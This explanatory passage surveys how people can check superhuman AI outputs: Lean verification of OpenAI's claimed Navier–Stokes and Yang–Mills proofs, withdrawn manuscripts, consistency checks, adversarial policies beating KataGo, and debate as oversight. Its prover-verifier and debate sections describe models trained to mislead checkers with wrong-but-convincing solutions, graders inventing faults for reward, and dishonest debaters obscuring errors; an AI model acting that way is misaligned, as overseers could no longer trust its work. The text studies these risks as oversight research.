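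The official problem offers four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them would settle it. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, the two in which the motion breaks down. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* contains formal statements of all four in Lean. Because OpenAI did not write this version, mathematicians can compare OpenAI's formal statement with it and more easily notice a convenient change in the wording.

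Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't match OpenAI's written one. At one step, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean results need m + 5, a stronger assumption that makes them weaker than the written claim. At another step, the two proofs differ in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check therefore can't show that the written proof is right, though they don't claim it is wrong.

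The theorem seems better supported than the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Mathematicians would read the written proof to learn why the fluid's motion breaks down. So the Lean code supports the conclusion but not the written explanation, much as KataGo's agreement supported move 37 but not the commentators' reasons for it.

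Official acceptance will take longer. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, described the problem as "apparently" solved and said the proof still had to be analysed. Under the institute's rules, a proof must be published in a qualifying outlet, have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

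### 722 manuscripts, fewer than half with a formal proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

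Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If outsiders found it within a day, at least some of the papers are clear enough to check by reading, which would be mildly encouraging.

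The results without Lean versions deserve more suspicion than the results as a whole. Suppose 90 of 100 claimed theorems are true and 42 have correct formal proofs. All 10 false ones must be among the other 58, so about 17% of those are false, compared with 10% overall. But a missing Lean version isn't always evidence of an error, since some fields use definitions that nobody has yet written in Lean.

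Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help mathematicians estimate how often the model produces a convincing but wrong proof, especially since, according to thezvi, the prompt included an instruction to present a full solution even if the problem was open.

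Checking by hand is slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged in February that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in number theory, his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would at least have shown reviewers where their time was most needed.

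### Correct proofs that nobody understands

A proof can pass every formal check without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. The clearest case so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense, which is half of another Millennium problem.

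Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how a committee of five outside physicists assessed the claim. They checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and in November they said they were satisfied. They also said that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

This is a reasonable way to divide the work. The physicists judged whether the formal statement was the right one to prove, which people can do, and left Lean to check the proof. But Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it was the wrong statement. The official description of the problem excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and Woit says that OpenAI proved only weak existence. In Mint,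 Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean can't settle a disagreement about which theorem people wanted.

The committee later released the written proof. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, its assessments of the Yang–Mills material mainly check that the Lean version agrees with the written claims. This may be enough for an engineer who needs only the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another theory needs to know which ideas make the proof work. The researchers who studied knots had this kind of understanding once they had defined the natural slope.

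### Answers that have to agree

Mathematical proof can't settle most questions, such as whether a defendant should get bail or whether a chess position is slightly better for White. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose asking a system several questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

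In chess, someone can swap the colours of all the pieces, flip the board and change whose turn it is. Whatever advantage White had now belongs to Black. If v is a program's evaluation from White's side,

v(position) = −v(swapped position).

Suppose a chess program gives White +0.4 in one position and +0.1 in the same position with the colors swapped, where −0.4 would be consistent with the first evaluation. The two evaluations are inconsistent by 0.5, so at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more, whatever the true value is. Fluri and colleagues found that a very strong chess program sometimes gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions.

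The researchers also checked forecasts for contradictions. The probabilities that something happens and that it doesn't must add up to 100%, so answers of 60% and 55% can't both be right. A sporting record can only improve or stay the same, but GPT-4 predicted records that got worse in later years. In a legal test, a model acting as a judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

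The bail test depends on a human judgment that a judge shouldn't be more lenient with a defendant who has committed more crimes. That rule seems safe, but unlike the symmetry of a chessboard, it could have exceptions. As systems improve, testers will have to be more careful with such rules, since a superhuman system might break one for a good reason.

Passing a consistency test doesn't show that the answers are right. A chess program that rated every position as exactly equal would never fail the colour-swap test. A forecaster's probabilities could also be consistent but wrong, for example if they gave one candidate a 90% chance and the other 10% when the second candidate is far ahead.

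Inconsistency can still be a useful warning. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures it by how much money someone could make by betting against a forecaster. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Forecasters that were more consistent on measures of this kind also tended to predict real outcomes more accurately. The correlation might not hold if developers trained models to pass these tests, because a model can become consistent without learning anything about elections.

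### Strong on average, wrong in a particular position

A superhuman system's long record of wins doesn't guarantee that its next answer is right. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to look for weaknesses in KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. They win by leading KataGo into positions where it makes serious mistakes, not by playing Go well in general. Human experts learned to use the strategy, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

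The researchers also found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that its developers had trained to resist the attack. Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

KataGo may still have been right about move 37, since Lee and AlphaGo weren't trying to exploit a weakness in it. But a single position may be of a kind that rarely came up in the games used to rate KataGo. Agreement among several programs is also less reassuring if they share a weakness, as these did.

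A faithful explanation doesn't remove this problem, but it can help someone catch the mistake. If KataGo misjudges a position because it treats a group of stones as safe, and an explanation correctly reports this, a player can check whether the stones really are safe.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI system's answer, so describing the system's reasoning isn't enough by itself. Fok and Weld say this is why people given an AI system's advice and explanations so rarely do better than both the system alone and people alone.

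For example, someone who sees only the advice "take the left exit" for a maze has to solve the maze to check it. If the system also draws its route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five maze studies with 731 people. Explanations reduced people's tendency to accept wrong advice when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze.

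By contrast, a heat map that marks the optic disc doesn't help a doctor verify that an eye belongs to a man. The doctor would also need to know what a man's optic disc looks like, and the map doesn't show that. Fok and Weld think most tasks are more like this one than like the maze, whatever the explanation method.

Some answers take years to check. If a model predicts that a patient will develop a disease within ten years, no explanation lets the doctor verify the prediction today. Fok and Weld's theory implies that an explanation will do little to improve the doctor's decision in such cases. Defenders of opaque systems would rely instead on the model's record in testing.

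But explanations can be useful before anyone has to make a decision. The edited images that revealed eyeliner as a cue for anaemia gave researchers a reason to test the model on women without make-up. That could improve many later decisions, even though the images didn't verify any patient's blood level. Fok and Weld's argument is convincing for a doctor judging one answer about one patient, but much less so for people deciding whether a hospital should use the model.

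Parts of an explanation may also be quick to check even if the prediction isn't. If the explanation cites a kidney test result that the laboratory recorded incorrectly, the doctor can discard the prediction without waiting ten years. Finding no such mistake is weaker evidence that the prediction is right, since it could still be wrong for other reasons.

### Training a model to be checkable

If checking is so valuable, developers could train models to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems:

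1. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. In some rounds its job is to be helpful and correct, and in others to write wrong solutions that look right.
2. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
3. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that do.
4. The researchers repeat the process, so that the verifier has to catch increasingly subtle errors.

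As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover's solutions fooled them more often, so the procedure also trains a model to mislead people. Training for checkability also produced somewhat less accurate solutions than training only for correct answers. The researchers could correct the verifier because they knew the right answers to the problems, but no one has those answers for a question beyond every expert.

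*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, extends the idea to complete proofs in ordinary mathematical language. One model writes a proof and another grades it. The grader could earn a reward for a low score even if it invented the faults, so a third model checks whether the faults it reports are real. This raised the average quality of the grader's reports, as scored by the third model, from 0.85 to 0.96. Using a lot of computation, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates.

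Experts can grade Putnam answers, so they could tell that the method worked. On a research problem, people could rely only on agreement among the models, and the models may all miss the same gap.

OpenAI's October manuscripts give a small example of how little a model's opinion of a result settles. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about some of the results, and its response called at least one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination". GPT-5.6 Sol may have found a real error, or it may have failed to follow a newer model's argument.

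A model's objection is more useful when it identifies something people can look up. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the suspect step in the Navier–Stokes paper, it found the difference between four and five derivatives in under four minutes. They had told it which step worried them, so its agreement alone is weak evidence. But it cited the page of the paper and the lines of code, so anyone who can read both can compare them.

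### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to get such objections routinely. Two models argue for different answers, and a person who couldn't judge the question alone decides which made the better case. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debate might then narrow a long argument to one disputed step that the judge can check.

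Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. These are large improvements, but the judges lacked a text, which is easier to make up for than a lack of ability. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

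*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses models' Elo ratings to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger system. With a gap of 400 points, debate succeeded about 52% of the time, compared with 9% to 14% for the three other oversight games tested. Even 52% is far too low for anyone to rely on a single verdict, and success rates fell further as the gap grew.

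In theory, a dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that finding its error would take the honest debater an impossible amount of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) tries to solve this by having one model split its claim into smaller ones and its opponent give each a probability, so the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in those probabilities.

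A long mathematical proof may not meet that condition. If a proof needs 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.99% likely to be right, the whole proof is about 90% likely to be right. At 99.9% per step, that falls to 37%. Few judges could tell 99.99% confidence from 99.9%. One wrong sign invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts.
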